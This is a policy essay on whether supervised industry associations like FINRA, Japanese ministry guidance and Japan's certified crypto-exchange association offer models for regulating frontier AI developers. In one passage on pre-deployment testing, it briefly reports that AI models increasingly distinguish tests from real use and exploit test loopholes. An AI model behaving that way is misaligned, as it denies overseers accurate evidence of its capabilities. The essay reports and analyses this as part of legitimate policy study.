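# State-supervised industry associations as regulators of frontier AI safety

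## What a supervised industry association is and what regulating frontier AI requires

An industry association acts on behalf of its members, the companies of one industry. Most associations lobby governments, publish statistics and hold conferences. Some also write rules for their members, inspect them and punish violations, while a government agency approves the rules, reviews the decisions and can act in the association's place. Such a body is a supervised association, and the agency is its supervisor. American stockbrokers, electricity companies and racehorse trainers all work under one. In the summer of 2026, Google, the chief executive of its AI laboratory and, according to press reports, the US Treasury Secretary each backed a supervised association for the companies that build the most capable AI models (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*).

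Supervised industry associations are appealing because companies know things that officials do not. That knowledge is also a danger, because a company that understands the rules better than the official reading them is well placed to write weak rules.

### From trade lobby to government agency

Industries and governments divide the work of regulation in several ways. Five of them, in order of how much the state does:

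| Form | Who writes the rules | What a company risks by refusing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade lobby | Nobody | Nothing | National Association of Manufacturers (US) |
| Voluntary code | The association, sometimes in talks with an agency | Bad publicity, or a law in place of the code | Australian supermarkets' code for checkout scanners |
| Certified association | The association, once an agency has recognised it under a statute | Expulsion, after which it answers to the agency directly | Japan's association of crypto-asset exchanges |
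| Statutory self-regulatory organisation | The association, with the supervisor's approval | Fines, suspension, or loss of the right to do business | FINRA, for US brokers |
| Government agency | The agency | Penalties under public law | US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |

A manufacturer that quits its lobby group loses little more than lobbying. Australian retailers' code on scanned prices was voluntary too, but it was backed by the threat of legislation and enforced by shoppers. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes how the retailers' association negotiated the code with the competition authority and consumer groups after one Australian parliament had received a bill to require a price label on every item. The code entitled shoppers to free goods if they scanned at the wrong price, and the retailers avoided the labelling requirement.

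AI companies are at about this level or a little below it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, a document that sets out how the developer plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. Each company writes its own framework and can change it. The industry also has an association, the Frontier Model Forum, whose *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum helps its members coordinate on risk management but cannot force them to do anything.

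The next two forms are both supervised associations. In the Japanese form, certification, a statute lets an agency recognise an industry association as a self-regulator. Japan's Financial Services Agency did this for crypto-asset exchanges in 2018. The American form is the self-regulatory organisation (SRO), whose rules bind its members by force of statute. Thomas gives its main features as mandatory membership, industry funding, and a supervisor that can direct or veto the SRO's actions.

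The AI proposals are modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit SRO that US brokerage firms must join to trade securities. FINRA's *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026) describes the organisation as working under the SEC's supervision but "not part of the government". Its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) lists about 3,200 member firms with 630,000 registered people. The SEC sets broad policy and examines FINRA, while FINRA examines the brokers, monitors trading and disciplines offenders from day to day. Most of its money comes from members' fees and none from taxpayers, and it must file any new fee with the SEC. Thomas counts 12 public governors on its board and 10 from the industry. In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 risk-based examinations of firms and worked on more than 6,500 examinations or investigations for cause. It suspended 235 people, barred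 187, suspended four firms and expelled one. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* puts that year's fines at $74.2 million.

### Frontier AI and the companies that build it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. General-purpose models can do a wide variety of tasks, from writing code to answering questions in chemistry. The companies that train frontier models are called frontier developers, and there are few of them. *AI Chip Users* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, lists five American developers with the most computing power: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI also counts the leading Chinese laboratories as frontier developers because their models are competitive, even though the laboratories have fewer chips.

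A regulator needs a more precise criterion than "most capable". Thomas would start with any company that maintains a model trained on 10²⁶ or more floating point operations, the individual arithmetic steps in a training run, and he thinks only a handful of models on the market meet that threshold. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law likewise defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a high-compute model. Epoch AI warns that a fixed threshold will either catch a large number of models or have to rise over time. Such a threshold can also miss models because, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*, a developer can make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer or try an answer many times. In his illustration, a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass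 might take only 10²⁴ in a model that uses these methods.

A supervisor could get to know each of the few frontier AI companies very well, but shutting one down would have national consequences. FINRA, by contrast, had 3,184 member firms in 2025, of which 2,832 were small, so when it expels one, investors have thousands of others to turn to. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, expects an AI equivalent to have perhaps a dozen members, each with outsized political influence.

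Frontier AI also changes faster than statutes do. Thomas notes that rules fitted to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4 three years later. Spending on computing gives some sense of the pace since then. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma": officials may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for proof.

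Regulating frontier AI requires experienced AI engineers, who cost roughly $1 million a year each on Thomas's benchmark, more than Congress pays civil servants. Much of the evidence a regulator would need is also private. Details of training data, training methods and safety tests belong to the companies or are known only to their staff. Epoch AI mostly has to estimate even how many chips a developer uses, working from power capacity and spending, with wide margins of error.

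The companies may also lack part of the evidence. Pre-deployment testing checks a model for dangerous capabilities and behaviour before the developer releases it or uses it internally. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, and to exploit loopholes in the test, so testing can miss a dangerous capability. The usual case for self-regulation rests on insiders knowing the truth, as a broker who cheats a client does. That case is weaker for frontier AI because a developer may not know what its model will do outside the laboratory.

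Finally, much of the harm from frontier AI would fall on people who have no dealings with the developer. FINRA ordered $17.1 million in restitution in 2025, which is a sensible way to compensate cheated investors but would not remedy an epidemic. The developers themselves list biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and AI systems acting on their own among the gravest risks. A lawsuit after the fact would come too late, and Thomas adds that a company expecting a catastrophe to bankrupt it anyway has little reason to fear damages.

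Competition makes this worse, since a company that tests for longer releases later and loses customers. Thomas cites Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models in 2026, saying that unilateral promises made little sense with rivals "blazing ahead". He also cites OpenAI, which cut the time it spends on pre-deployment testing. He concludes that mandatory membership would end the race because everyone would carry the same burden, but that follows only if every serious rival is a member.

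### Enforced self-regulation and the pyramid of sanctions

The theory behind supervised associations owes a good deal to John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist who interviewed executives about corporate crime. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, noticed that companies often inspected themselves more thoroughly than governments did. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters turned up unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The health department sent one inspector, for one day a year, and the staff knew when he was coming. An industry association could do something similar across many firms. In 1968 FINRA's forerunner inspected 45 percent of its members. The following year the SEC reached 5.5 percent of the dealers who had not joined. (These are old figures, and they count visits without recording what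 the visits found.)

Braithwaite concluded from this that companies were better able than governments to regulate company conduct, but not more willing. Left alone, they would stop the violations that cost them money and some that cost them nothing, but would commonly ignore the rest.

His answer was to make self-regulation compulsory. The government would require each company to write rules for its own circumstances. After hearing from citizens' groups, an agency would approve the rules or send them back as too weak. The company would pay for an internal inspection group, and government inspectors would mainly check that this group was independent and tough. If managers overruled the group, its director would have to tell the agency or face criminal charges. Breaking the company's own approved rules would be an offence. American coal companies already wrote their own plans for holding up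 mine roofs, subject to official approval. Ayres and Braithwaite report that an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company got 60 days in jail for departing from one of these plans, after a roof fall killed a miner.

Ayres, a law professor, and Braithwaite separate this from "co-regulation", where an industry association does the regulating and the government oversees or ratifies its work. A supervised association is a form of co-regulation, backed by statute in the American case. Ayres and Braithwaite treat the two approaches as rough equivalents, halfway between trusting companies and commanding them, but the difference matters more for frontier AI. SB 53 already requires developers to adopt their own written governance frameworks, which resembles the first step of Braithwaite's scheme. But rules fitted to each company burden each one differently, and the race between them can continue, whereas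 an association can write one rule for all of them.

Either way, something has to make the companies take the rules seriously, and for this the two authors propose a pyramid of sanctions. An agency starts at the wide base with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil penalty, then prosecutes, then suspends the company's licence, and at the narrow top revokes it for good. If the company returns to compliance, the agency forgives it. The middle steps matter because a regulator whose only sanction is very severe often cannot use it. Their example is a broadcasting agency that can only take a station off the air. Stations know it will not do so over a modest offence, so its threats are not credible. Escalation also removes the incentive to stall. If penalties stay flat, a rational company will haggle for as long as it can, even over a rule that would be cheap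 to obey.

A second pyramid applies to the industry as a whole. Self-regulation is at the bottom, followed by enforced self-regulation, then direct government command with discretionary punishment, and finally command with mandatory punishment. The industry stays at a lower level only as long as it makes that level work. The government backstop is the supervisor's credible power to write the rules or punish violations itself if the association does not. In this theory, that power makes the association behave.

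The evidence for the pyramid is thinner than its fame suggests. Ayres and Braithwaite point to a study of 96 Australian regulators in which one cluster of agencies, which they call the "benign big guns", held enormous powers and hardly ever used them. They concede that the data could not measure whether these agencies achieved more than others, and they offer the pattern as a basis for speculation.

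Frontier AI poses two problems for the theory. A threat to revoke the licence of one of five leading developers might be as hard to believe as a threat to close the television station, so the regulator would have to rely mainly on middle steps such as extra tests, closer monitoring, fines and the suspension of a single model. Starting with persuasion also assumes that the regulator will have another chance to act if persuasion fails, and with an irreversible harm it may not. Ayres and Braithwaite did allow for some non-negotiable limits. They wanted a national maximum for coal dust in mines, and wanted any mine that could not meet it to close. A rule against releasing a model that has failed a test for help with biological weapons looks like a limit of that sort.

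### Four tests

Whether a supervised association could regulate frontier developers comes down to reach, knowledge, enforcement and independence.

Reach means that the body binds every developer that matters. The Frontier Model Forum does not include even all five of the largest American developers, since SpaceXAI is not on its member list. Chinese companies would be harder still to bind, and several of them publish their models' weights, the files that anyone can download to run a model. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best such models trailed the closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Ansari observes that controls applied through a cloud platform stop working once the model runs on the user's own machine.

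A supervised industry association needs to be able to find out what its members are doing, including with models they have not released. It might use its own staff, engineers on loan from members, or external auditors who check developers' safety practices and claims. If it relies on auditors, someone has to check them too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an independent body to oversee the auditors and suggests drawing lessons from FINRA and its counterpart for the electricity grid.

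To enforce its rules effectively, the association or its supervisor must be able to hold back a release that one of the five largest members badly wants, even when a competitor has just released something better. Fining a small company is little evidence of that ability.

An association is independent if it serves the public even when that costs its funders money. A regulator that instead serves the companies it regulates is captured. FINRA gave its members $150 million in rebates in 2025. A non-profit that aims to break even has good reasons to do this, but a supervisor would still want to know that the inspection budget had not suffered. As a safeguard, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving citizens' groups a formal place alongside the agency and the industry. Thomas prefers a board with a majority of independent governors. He also wants engineers from the member companies on the committees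 that draft the rules, because they know the most. That would add to the association's knowledge, but it would also let the companies' employees help write the rules their employers must follow.

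## How Japanese ministries governed through industry associations

For most of the postwar period, Japanese companies helped write the rules they were expected to follow. A ministry talked to an industry association, the association divided the burden among its members, and most members complied although no law required them to. This method worked well in some industries and failed badly in others, and the differences bear directly on whether it could work for AI developers.

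The ministries' main tool was administrative guidance (*gyosei shido*), a request from an agency that a company act in a certain way. Nakagawa (1998) explains in *Administrative Guidance* that such a request is not legally binding and must fall within the agency's statutory "duties and functions". Each ministry's founding statute lists these in broad terms, so ministries can make a wide range of requests. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) was responsible for steel, so it could ask steelmakers to cut output even though no statute gave it power over how much they made.

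Agencies everywhere make informal requests, but Upham (1996) argues in *Privatized Regulation* that Japanese ministries were unusual in how much decision-making they handed to private parties. By law, the ministry was supposed to choose the best applicant for a new television licence. In practice, it had the applicants bargain among themselves until only one was left, then gave that one the licence.

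### One round of guidance

The cement industry illustrates these steps. Japanese cement makers began to lose their competitive position after the 1973 oil shock, partly because of problems among their customers, the small firms that mix and deliver concrete. By 1977 there were more than 4,000 of these firms. MITI feared a price war but had no power to stop new firms from opening.

MITI had to organise the concrete firms before it could consult them. In 1976 it formed a joint committee with the cement makers' association and the concrete firms' federation, and the committee grouped the firms into cooperatives. Small firms had a reason to join because cooperatives qualified for government subsidies.

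The cooperatives then exchanged demand forecasts and investment plans, coordinated cuts in capacity and formed joint sales companies. In 1984 the cement makers themselves came under a statute for depressed industries, which let them cut capacity together without breaking antitrust law. MITI could not force any company to take part, and the statute gave it no control over imports, which were much cheaper.

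Reporting made up for some of this. Companies filed information with MITI, and Upham describes the ministry as the cartel's information clearinghouse. In December 1984 MITI also tightened the tests for imported cement and required concrete firms that used it to go to a semi-public testing body, so the industry quickly learned who was buying abroad. The Cement Association's people also followed trucks carrying imported cement to see where they went.

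Other companies applied most of the pressure on firms that broke ranks. Cement makers cut off supplies to anyone who bought imports, truckers refused to carry foreign cement, and builders agreed to buy only from association members. With small steel mills, the ministry applied more of the pressure itself. It created loan guarantee funds for firms that cooperated and reserved government foreign aid orders for suppliers that met its price and investment conditions. It also reportedly offered to let holdouts expand later if they complied.

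Between 1986 and 1993, published cement prices in Japan averaged 68 percent above the price of imports, yet imports never took even five percent of the market. Japanese builders and their customers paid the higher prices. The ministry had almost no enforcement power, but the arrangement held because cheating cost the other association members money, which gave them a reason to watch for it, and because trucks full of cement are easy to follow. Rivals of an AI developer that cut short a safety test would have the same reason to watch, but they could observe much less.

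### Sumitomo Metals and the coal quota

MITI's most famous use of pressure came in the steel industry in 1965, and scholars still disagree about who won. The standard account treats the episode as evidence of the ministry's power. In *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?*, Miwa and Ramseyer (2002) examined newspapers from the time and concluded that this account is wrong.

Demand for steel had fallen, and on July 12 the presidents of the six major producers agreed to hold output for July to September at 90 percent of the rate of the previous October to March. They wanted MITI to endorse the cut, hoping this would protect them from antitrust prosecution and keep each of them to the deal. Upham gave the ministry a larger part in an earlier account, his 1987 book on Japanese law. He wrote that an industry committee decided a reduction was necessary, and MITI's Heavy Industries Bureau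 then asked for a cartel.

Sumitomo Metals, one of the six, objected to its share. It had invested aggressively in new equipment and exported more than its rivals, so a percentage cut from past output hurt it more, and it wanted exports left out of the quotas. It complied through the summer while arguing for this change, but in November it announced that it would stop cooperating. On November 19 MITI's vice-minister, Shigeru Sahashi, said the ministry would use its import controls to limit Sumitomo's supply of coking coal, which steelmakers need for their blast furnaces. Sumitomo threatened to sue.

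MITI's threat to restrict Sumitomo's coal was weaker than it sounded. Sumitomo had two months' supply of coal in reserve and planned to produce about 10 percent more than its quota. If MITI allotted it only the coal it needed for the quota, the reserve would cover the extra output for twenty months. To run the reserve down in six months, MITI would have had to cut the company's coal by a third, and Sumitomo said it would then import pig iron, which was free of controls. MITI controlled coal imports only because mining villages mattered to the ruling party.

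MITI then allotted Sumitomo the coal for its full quota, and the two sides settled in mid-January 1966. Sumitomo had exceeded its October to December allocation by 88,000 tons, 55,000 of which it had exported. The industry ignored the exports and deducted only the other 33,000 tons from the company's next allocation. According to Upham, Sumitomo's president had by then promised the other steelmakers his cooperation, and the concession was minor because the cartel ended in August 1966 anyway. Miwa and Ramseyer read the end of the cartel as another win for Sumitomo, whose president had just announced that he would ignore any limits that continued into October.

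The tonnages make it hard to call this a defeat for Sumitomo, which got what it wanted on exports, its main demand, within weeks. But it also accepted the cut in its domestic sales and rejoined the cartel. MITI allotted it only enough coal to fill its quota, which looks a lot like a mild version of the threat, though Miwa and Ramseyer count the allotment as proof that MITI never punished the company. The safest conclusion is that MITI could bring a large company with ample coal stocks back into negotiations but could not dictate the terms. Sumitomo's willingness to go to court seems to have mattered as much as its coal.

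### The legal limits

MITI had good reason to avoid a lawsuit, as a court ruling showed four years later. Japan had joined the American-led embargo on selling sensitive technology to communist countries, and MITI refused an export permit for industrial equipment that a Japanese group wanted to show at trade fairs in Beijing and Shanghai. In 1969 the Tokyo District Court held the refusal illegal. It ruled that the trade statute let MITI refuse a permit only for direct economic reasons, which did not include fear of American retaliation.

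In 1985, the Supreme Court ruled on withheld permits in a case about an apartment building in Shinagawa, a ward of Tokyo. Neighbours opposed the building, so city officials advised the developer to negotiate with them, and the Tokyo government held back the building permit in the meantime. The court ruled that Tokyo could wait as long as the talks had a chance of success and the developer had not made a "clear and sincere" refusal to cooperate. Any delay after that was illegal unless the refusal was so unreasonable that it offended society's shared sense of justice. Tokyo owed damages for the illegal delay.

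Miwa and Ramseyer present the ruling as a defeat for the government. Nakagawa reads it as friendlier to officials, because it recognises that a company in a dispute with its neighbours has some social obligation to try to cooperate. Both readings fit, because the ruling limits guidance but also gives officials time to use it. If an AI regulator could lawfully hold up a release while it asked the developer to talk, a delay of some weeks might be a sufficient penalty.

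The Supreme Court was stricter where officials wanted something for themselves or their city. Musashino, a Tokyo suburb, had asked developers to contribute money for schools and parks, and refused water connections to one that would not follow its guidance. Prosecutors charged the mayor, and the court upheld his conviction in 1989. In 1993 it ruled that a city may seek such contributions only if they are truly voluntary, even if residents support the policy. By then the court had also ruled, in the oil cartel cases, that companies that fix prices together generally cannot use a ministry's guidance as a defense.

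The Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 turned much of this into general rules. Its chapter on guidance, which Japanese Law Translation, the government's translation service, publishes in English, starts from the principle that officials must stay within their agency's business and rely on voluntary cooperation. They may not treat a company worse because it refused. Nor may they force compliance by hinting at a licensing power that they cannot use or do not intend to use. A company can ask for the guidance in writing, and the official must then supply it unless doing so would cause special administrative difficulty. (The Act does not apply to guidance from local governments, so it would not have covered the Shinagawa dispute itself.)

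These rules help companies that are ready to object, but Upham doubts that many are. A right to written guidance does little for a company that does not want to be seen asking for it. Outsiders such as consumers usually have no standing to sue, and insiders cannot sue until the bargaining is nearly over, when most of them have more to lose from a lawsuit than to gain.

### The convoy and the housing lenders

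The Ministry of Finance applied the same method to banks, where it eventually failed at great public expense. The policy was known as the convoy because all banks were to move at the speed of the slowest and none was to fail. The ministry controlled licences for new branches, limited competition over deposit rates, and arranged for strong banks to absorb weak ones. Curtis Milhaupt and Geoffrey Miller, two American law professors whom Upham cites, called the result a "regulatory cartel". The policy worked for decades, and no large city bank failed until 1997.

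By the late 1980s land prices had risen to extraordinary levels, and borrowing had financed much of the rise. In March 1990 the ministry issued guidance that banks' property lending should grow no faster than their total lending. The guidance left out the *jusen*, specialised housing lenders that banks and other financial institutions had founded in the 1970s. Banks had since moved into home loans themselves, and the jusen had turned to lending to property developers. The credit institutions of the farm cooperatives, which the Ministry of Agriculture also oversaw, could still lend to the jusen, and by 1995 these loans totalled about ¥5.5 trillion.

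The guidance held back the banks, but property lending continued through weaker, less closely watched companies. When land prices fell, the developers could not repay. The ministries responded with more guidance. They backed rescue plans that relied on lower interest rates, and in 1993 officials of the two ministries signed a private memorandum meant to put the responsibility on the founding banks and spare the farm lenders. Land prices kept falling, and the plans mostly gave losses more time to grow.

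The failure of seven jusen cost about ¥6.4 trillion. The founding banks gave up ¥3.5 trillion, other lenders ¥1.7 trillion and the farm institutions ¥530 billion. Taxpayers paid ¥685 billion, which covered most of the rest, and were furious. In 1998 the government moved bank supervision from the Ministry of Finance to a new agency, the forerunner of the Financial Services Agency, which now recognises Japan's crypto-asset association.

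Banks seem to have complied reasonably well with the 1990 limit, which suggests that compliance alone is a poor test of guidance. The limit left a gap at the boundary between two ministries' jurisdictions and between banks and bank-like companies. The convoy system then made matters worse, because a supervisor that has promised no institution will fail is slow to admit that several are already insolvent.

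### Why companies complied

Chalmers Johnson, whose 1982 history of MITI made the ministry famous abroad, put the main weight on state power. In his account officials led Japan's economic development, and their control of foreign currency, which importers needed, was the strongest instrument they ever had. Ulrike Schaede, a scholar of Japanese business, is quoted by Miwa and Ramseyer as writing in 1994 that officials had "numerous options to obstruct the business" of a company that ignored guidance. (She later gave more attention to the associations themselves, and argued that their self-regulation grew as the ministries retreated.)

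The legal scholar John Haley, by contrast, argued that ministries relied on requests because they usually had no legal power to give orders, so they had to bargain. On this view, compliance shows only that the ministry offered the industry something it could accept. Haley also thought that Sumitomo had forced MITI to retract its threat.

Upham argues that companies complied with ministry guidance mainly because both sides benefited. Guidance worked best where cooperation let companies charge higher prices, which provided the money to compensate everyone for complying. The ministry needed fewer staff and avoided politically dangerous choices. Officials also benefited personally, because a stable industry had jobs for them when they retired.

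The best evidence of how far ministries could enforce their guidance comes from companies that refused to follow it. In December 1984 Taiji Sato, who owned a chain of filling stations, notified MITI that he was importing 3,000 kilolitres of gasoline, which was legal, and planned to sell it ten percent below the going price. After the tanker reached Kobe, his bank withdrew its credit, apparently because the Ministry of Finance had advised banks not to lend to companies that defied national policy. He signed a promise to MITI that he would import no more gasoline. The state could still coerce a small company in debt, but it could not comfortably do so twice, and in 1985 parliament passed a law that in effect limited gasoline imports to the existing refiners.

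Tokyo Steel, a small-mill company, was in a better position to resist MITI. It had no debt and the newest technology, and it cut prices when MITI wanted them raised. It also had allies in the antitrust agency, parts of the ruling party and parts of the construction industry, which opposed giving MITI compulsory powers over steel. MITI and the big steelmakers spent about twenty years bringing the independent mills under their influence, and by the late 1980s Tokyo Steel was the only one still defying them.

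Mutual benefit explains more of this compliance than state power does. Cement makers cooperated for years with little compulsion because cooperation was profitable. Where there was no shared profit, as in Musashino, guidance collapsed once someone was determined enough to sue. But mutual benefit doesn't explain everything. Most developers around Tokyo complied for a decade or more before the courts ruled, and academics told Upham that most still complied afterwards. They had no obvious reason to do so except that they would need future permits from the same office.

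Miwa and Ramseyer argue that Japanese officials never had an industrial policy to enforce, which goes further than the evidence allows. They are convincing about Sumitomo, but cement is harder for them to explain because somebody was clearly controlling that market. They could answer that the cement companies controlled it with the ministry's help, which is fairly close to Upham's view. That explanation offers little reassurance to anyone who wants an association to serve the public.

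### What carries over to frontier AI

Frontier AI has some of the conditions that helped guidance to work. There are about as few leading American developers as there were steelmakers in 1965, and the cost of entry is enormous, which Upham thinks makes agreement easier. The developers would also deal with the same supervisor over every new model. A national ministry that will make many future decisions about a company can reward its cooperation or hold its defiance against it, and Upham sees this as the ministry's great advantage over a suburban government like Musashino's.

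The mutual benefit is much weaker for AI developers. Cement makers that obeyed got a higher price for their cement, while a developer that obeys a safety rule has to pay for testing and release its model later, which puts it closer to the Musashino builders than to the cement cartel. An association could make up for some of that by binding every rival to the same rule, but outsiders are harder to shut out than they were in cement. Truckers, builders and customs officials helped the cement industry keep out Korean cement, whereas a Chinese open-weight model can reach users without going through any of them.

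Regulation can also miss activity within a country, as it did with the jusen, Japan's housing loan companies. Any definition of frontier AI, such as a training compute threshold, gives developers a reason to move work just outside it. An association would need the authority to change the definition quickly, and a supervisor with jurisdiction over work on both sides of it.

Frontier developers also lack the dependence on a ministry that made Japanese guidance effective. MITI oversaw the steel industry and could at least threaten to use its trade controls. An American developer deals with several agencies, none of which oversees AI in that way, and it can raise money from investors around the world who don't take instructions from a finance ministry. Its position is closer to Tokyo Steel's than to Taiji Sato's, though it needs far more outside capital than Tokyo Steel did. Even in Japan, the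 Act of 1993 now forbids the retaliation that firms feared from a displeased ministry.

Japanese agencies have nevertheless carried the method over to AI. Yoshinaga (2025), in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, argues that companies there tend to follow non-binding AI guidelines because they fear damage to their reputation, loss of government support, or stricter rules later. She adds that leading companies feel committed to the guidelines because they sit on the commissions that write them. She extends the argument to foreign companies, which could face tighter oversight or limits on their operations. These reasons are plausible, but she gives no figures on compliance, and most of them are stronger for a company whose main market and regulators are Japanese.

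In June 2023, Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission issued OpenAI a warning, without legal force, over its transparency and data safeguards. *Japan's emerging framework for responsible AI* (Inoue and Kamata, 2025) reports that two years later the commission had issued no further public warnings and taken no specific enforcement action. Perhaps OpenAI did what the commission wanted, or perhaps the commission had no next step it was willing to take.

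## Japan's certified associations and its AI law

Japan has gone beyond informal guidance in some industries and written the industry association's role into law. The trade in crypto-assets (bitcoin and other digital tokens) is the closest of these to AI. The technology was new, companies understood it better than officials did, and a large theft pushed the government to act quickly.

### What certification involves

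An association of crypto exchanges can apply to the Financial Services Agency for certification under Japan's *Payment Services Act* (2009, Japanese Law Translation). The agency may certify it if it aims to protect users as well as develop the industry, has exchanges as members, and has the working methods, knowledge and money to do the job. None of the conditions concerns the association's independence from its members.

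A certified association writes rules for its members, investigates whether they obey those rules and the law, and handles customers' complaints. If a member exchange learns of conduct by any exchange, including a competitor, that weakens user protection, it must tell the association in the cases that a government order specifies. The association must normally share the information with other members who ask. A similar duty could be valuable for frontier AI, because rival engineers are among the few outsiders who might recognise a problem with a developer's model.

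The association's articles must let it suspend or restrict the rights of a member that breaks the rules, or expel it. The Act does not mention fines. Expulsion can threaten an exchange's business because an exchange needs the agency's registration to operate. The agency refuses to register any company that has neither joined the association nor adopted internal rules equivalent to the association's rules on protecting users, along with a system for enforcing them. If a registered exchange later meets neither condition, the agency may suspend its business for up to six months or revoke its registration.

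The agency keeps its own powers over the exchanges, including inspections and orders to improve. It can also inspect the association, order it to improve, and revoke its certification if it breaks the law. The articles on certified associations do not require the agency to approve each rule in advance, as the SEC does for FINRA.

### The crypto exchanges

In January 2018 hackers stole about ¥58 billion of customers' tokens from Coincheck, a Tokyo exchange that kept them in a wallet connected to the internet. Coincheck was still waiting for its registration. In March the registered exchanges founded an association, now called the Japan Virtual and Crypto Assets Exchange Association (JVCEA), and the Financial Services Agency certified it on October 24. According to Baker McKenzie's *Japanese Financial Services Agency Accredits the Japan Virtual Currency Exchange Association* (2018), its members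 included all sixteen registered exchanges, and its first rules took effect the day it was certified.

The arrangement was meant to produce rules quickly, and they came just nine months after the theft. A senior agency official said it was "better for experts to make rules in a timely manner than bureaucrats do" (quoted in Oman Observer's *Japan grants cryptocurrency industry self-regulatory status*, 2018).

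The association's most distinctive job is checking new coins. An exchange screens each coin it wants to offer, the association's staff review that screening, and the exchange then notifies the agency. This account comes from *第6回暗号資産制度に関するWG説明資料* (2025), slides that the association (JVCEA) and two crypto trade groups (JBA and JCBA) presented to a government advisory panel. The association also sets what exchanges must disclose about a coin, such as whether its issuer can create more of it, known weaknesses in its network, and past bugs and cyberattacks.

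The checks do stop some coins. The exchange bitbank's *金融審議会、第3回「暗号資産制度に関するWG」を開催* reports 105 approvals since 2020 and says about a fifth of coins were not approved. When issuers raise money by selling a new coin through an exchange, the association examines whether their business plans are feasible. The Financial Services Agency's *事務局説明資料（暗号資産に係る規制の見直しについて）* (2025), a paper for the same panel, reports that many of these coins now trade far below the price the first buyers paid. Token prices fall for many reasons, so this does not prove careless screening. But the agency also listed cases in which the terms of sale changed after the association had checked them.

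Another weakness is the documents that describe new coins. The Financial Services Agency's *金融審議会「暗号資産制度に関するワーキング・グループ」報告の概要* (2025) says the panel heard that these are often unclear and often do not match the code. An AI association that reviewed a developer's safety report without testing the model would have the same problem.

The statute requires exchanges to keep customers' tokens apart from their own, mostly in offline storage (cold wallets). They must match any customer tokens kept online with the same quantity of the same token from their own holdings, so that they can repay customers after a theft. The association adds its own security standards.

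These rules did not prevent the next large theft, in May 2024, when hackers took bitcoin worth about ¥48 billion from DMM Bitcoin, a registered exchange. Japanese and American investigators attributed the theft to a North Korean group that had first tricked an employee of the company supplying the exchange's wallet software. Because that supplier was not an exchange, it was neither registered nor under the association's rules. In its paper to the panel, the Financial Services Agency described recent thefts of this kind, including some from cold wallets, and concluded that leaving each exchange to supervise its own suppliers was not enough. It proposed that wallet suppliers notify the government, meet security duties and accept direct oversight, and that exchanges buy only from suppliers that had done so.

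The gap resembles the one that the housing lenders created in the Ministry of Finance's limits on property lending. Frontier developers have suppliers too, including cloud companies and contractors with access to unreleased models. An association of developers alone would have no authority over these suppliers.

By then the association had also been too slow for its supervisor, although speed was supposedly its main advantage. CoinDesk (2022) reported in July that the agency had reprimanded the association. Cointelegraph's *Japan’s crypto self-regulation ‘experiment’ not working* added that the agency was pressing it to introduce its anti-money-laundering rules faster. Both articles relied on another report, so they are weak evidence of what went wrong.

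The association's own slides from November 2025 are much better evidence. Seven years after certification, it told the panel that its monitoring was insufficient and that it had not built the staff or systems to look for unfair trading on its own initiative, though Japanese law did not yet ban insider trading in crypto-assets. It promised a screening committee of outsiders, more and better staff, higher fee income to pay for them, and a team to examine members' order and trading data. An association funded by its members' fees can find it hard to grow until its supervisor demands it.

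The two sets of proposals also differed on conflicts of interest. On November 7 the agency suggested stronger safeguards, such as banning the association's officers and staff from trading or holding crypto-assets. Nineteen days later the association proposed banning only trading and new holdings, and only for some officers and staff. People who already owned tokens could presumably keep them while judging the exchanges that sold them. This is a small example, but it suggests that industry bodies tend to bargain with their supervisors over restrictions on their own people.

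### From association rules to securities law

Parliament then voted on July 15, 2026 to move crypto-assets from the payments law to the Financial Instruments and Exchange Act, which covers shares and bonds. Bitcoin Magazine's *Japan Reclassifies Bitcoin and Crypto* (2026), citing the broadcaster NHK, reports that the change will take effect within a year, with a target of fiscal 2027. The payments law governs the exchanges until then.

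The new law raises the maximum prison sentence for trading without registration from three years to ten, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Boost Crypto Assets Regulation* (2026). It also bans insider trading. The Financial Services Agency had set out the wider plan in February in its *Overall Framework for Information Provision Regulations* (2026). Exchanges would need ¥50 million in capital instead of ¥10 million, and would have to keep reserves to compensate customers. The list of acts forbidden to exchanges, previously left to the association, would move into laws and regulations.

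The main reason for this change was that people were using crypto-assets differently, rather than a judgment that self-regulation had failed. The payments law treated crypto-assets as a means of payment, but in a survey the agency cited, the hope of a long-term rise in price made up 87 percent of users' reasons for trading. Under the February plan, the association keeps its role as a gatekeeper for new coins, and its rules still govern periodic disclosure for coins whose issuers do not raise money. The agency said, however, that a "substantial enhancement" of the association's organisation was necessary.

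This sequence might suit AI. An association wrote rules within months, the agency watched them work for several years, and parliament then enacted the ones that every exchange should follow. Surveillance went badly, and the new law gives the government's securities watchdog its own powers to investigate crime and seek financial penalties. The sequence's weakness is that two large thefts happened while the rules were maturing. Exchanges could repay their customers, but money cannot make up for the harm from some AI accidents.

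### Brokers, personal data and labels

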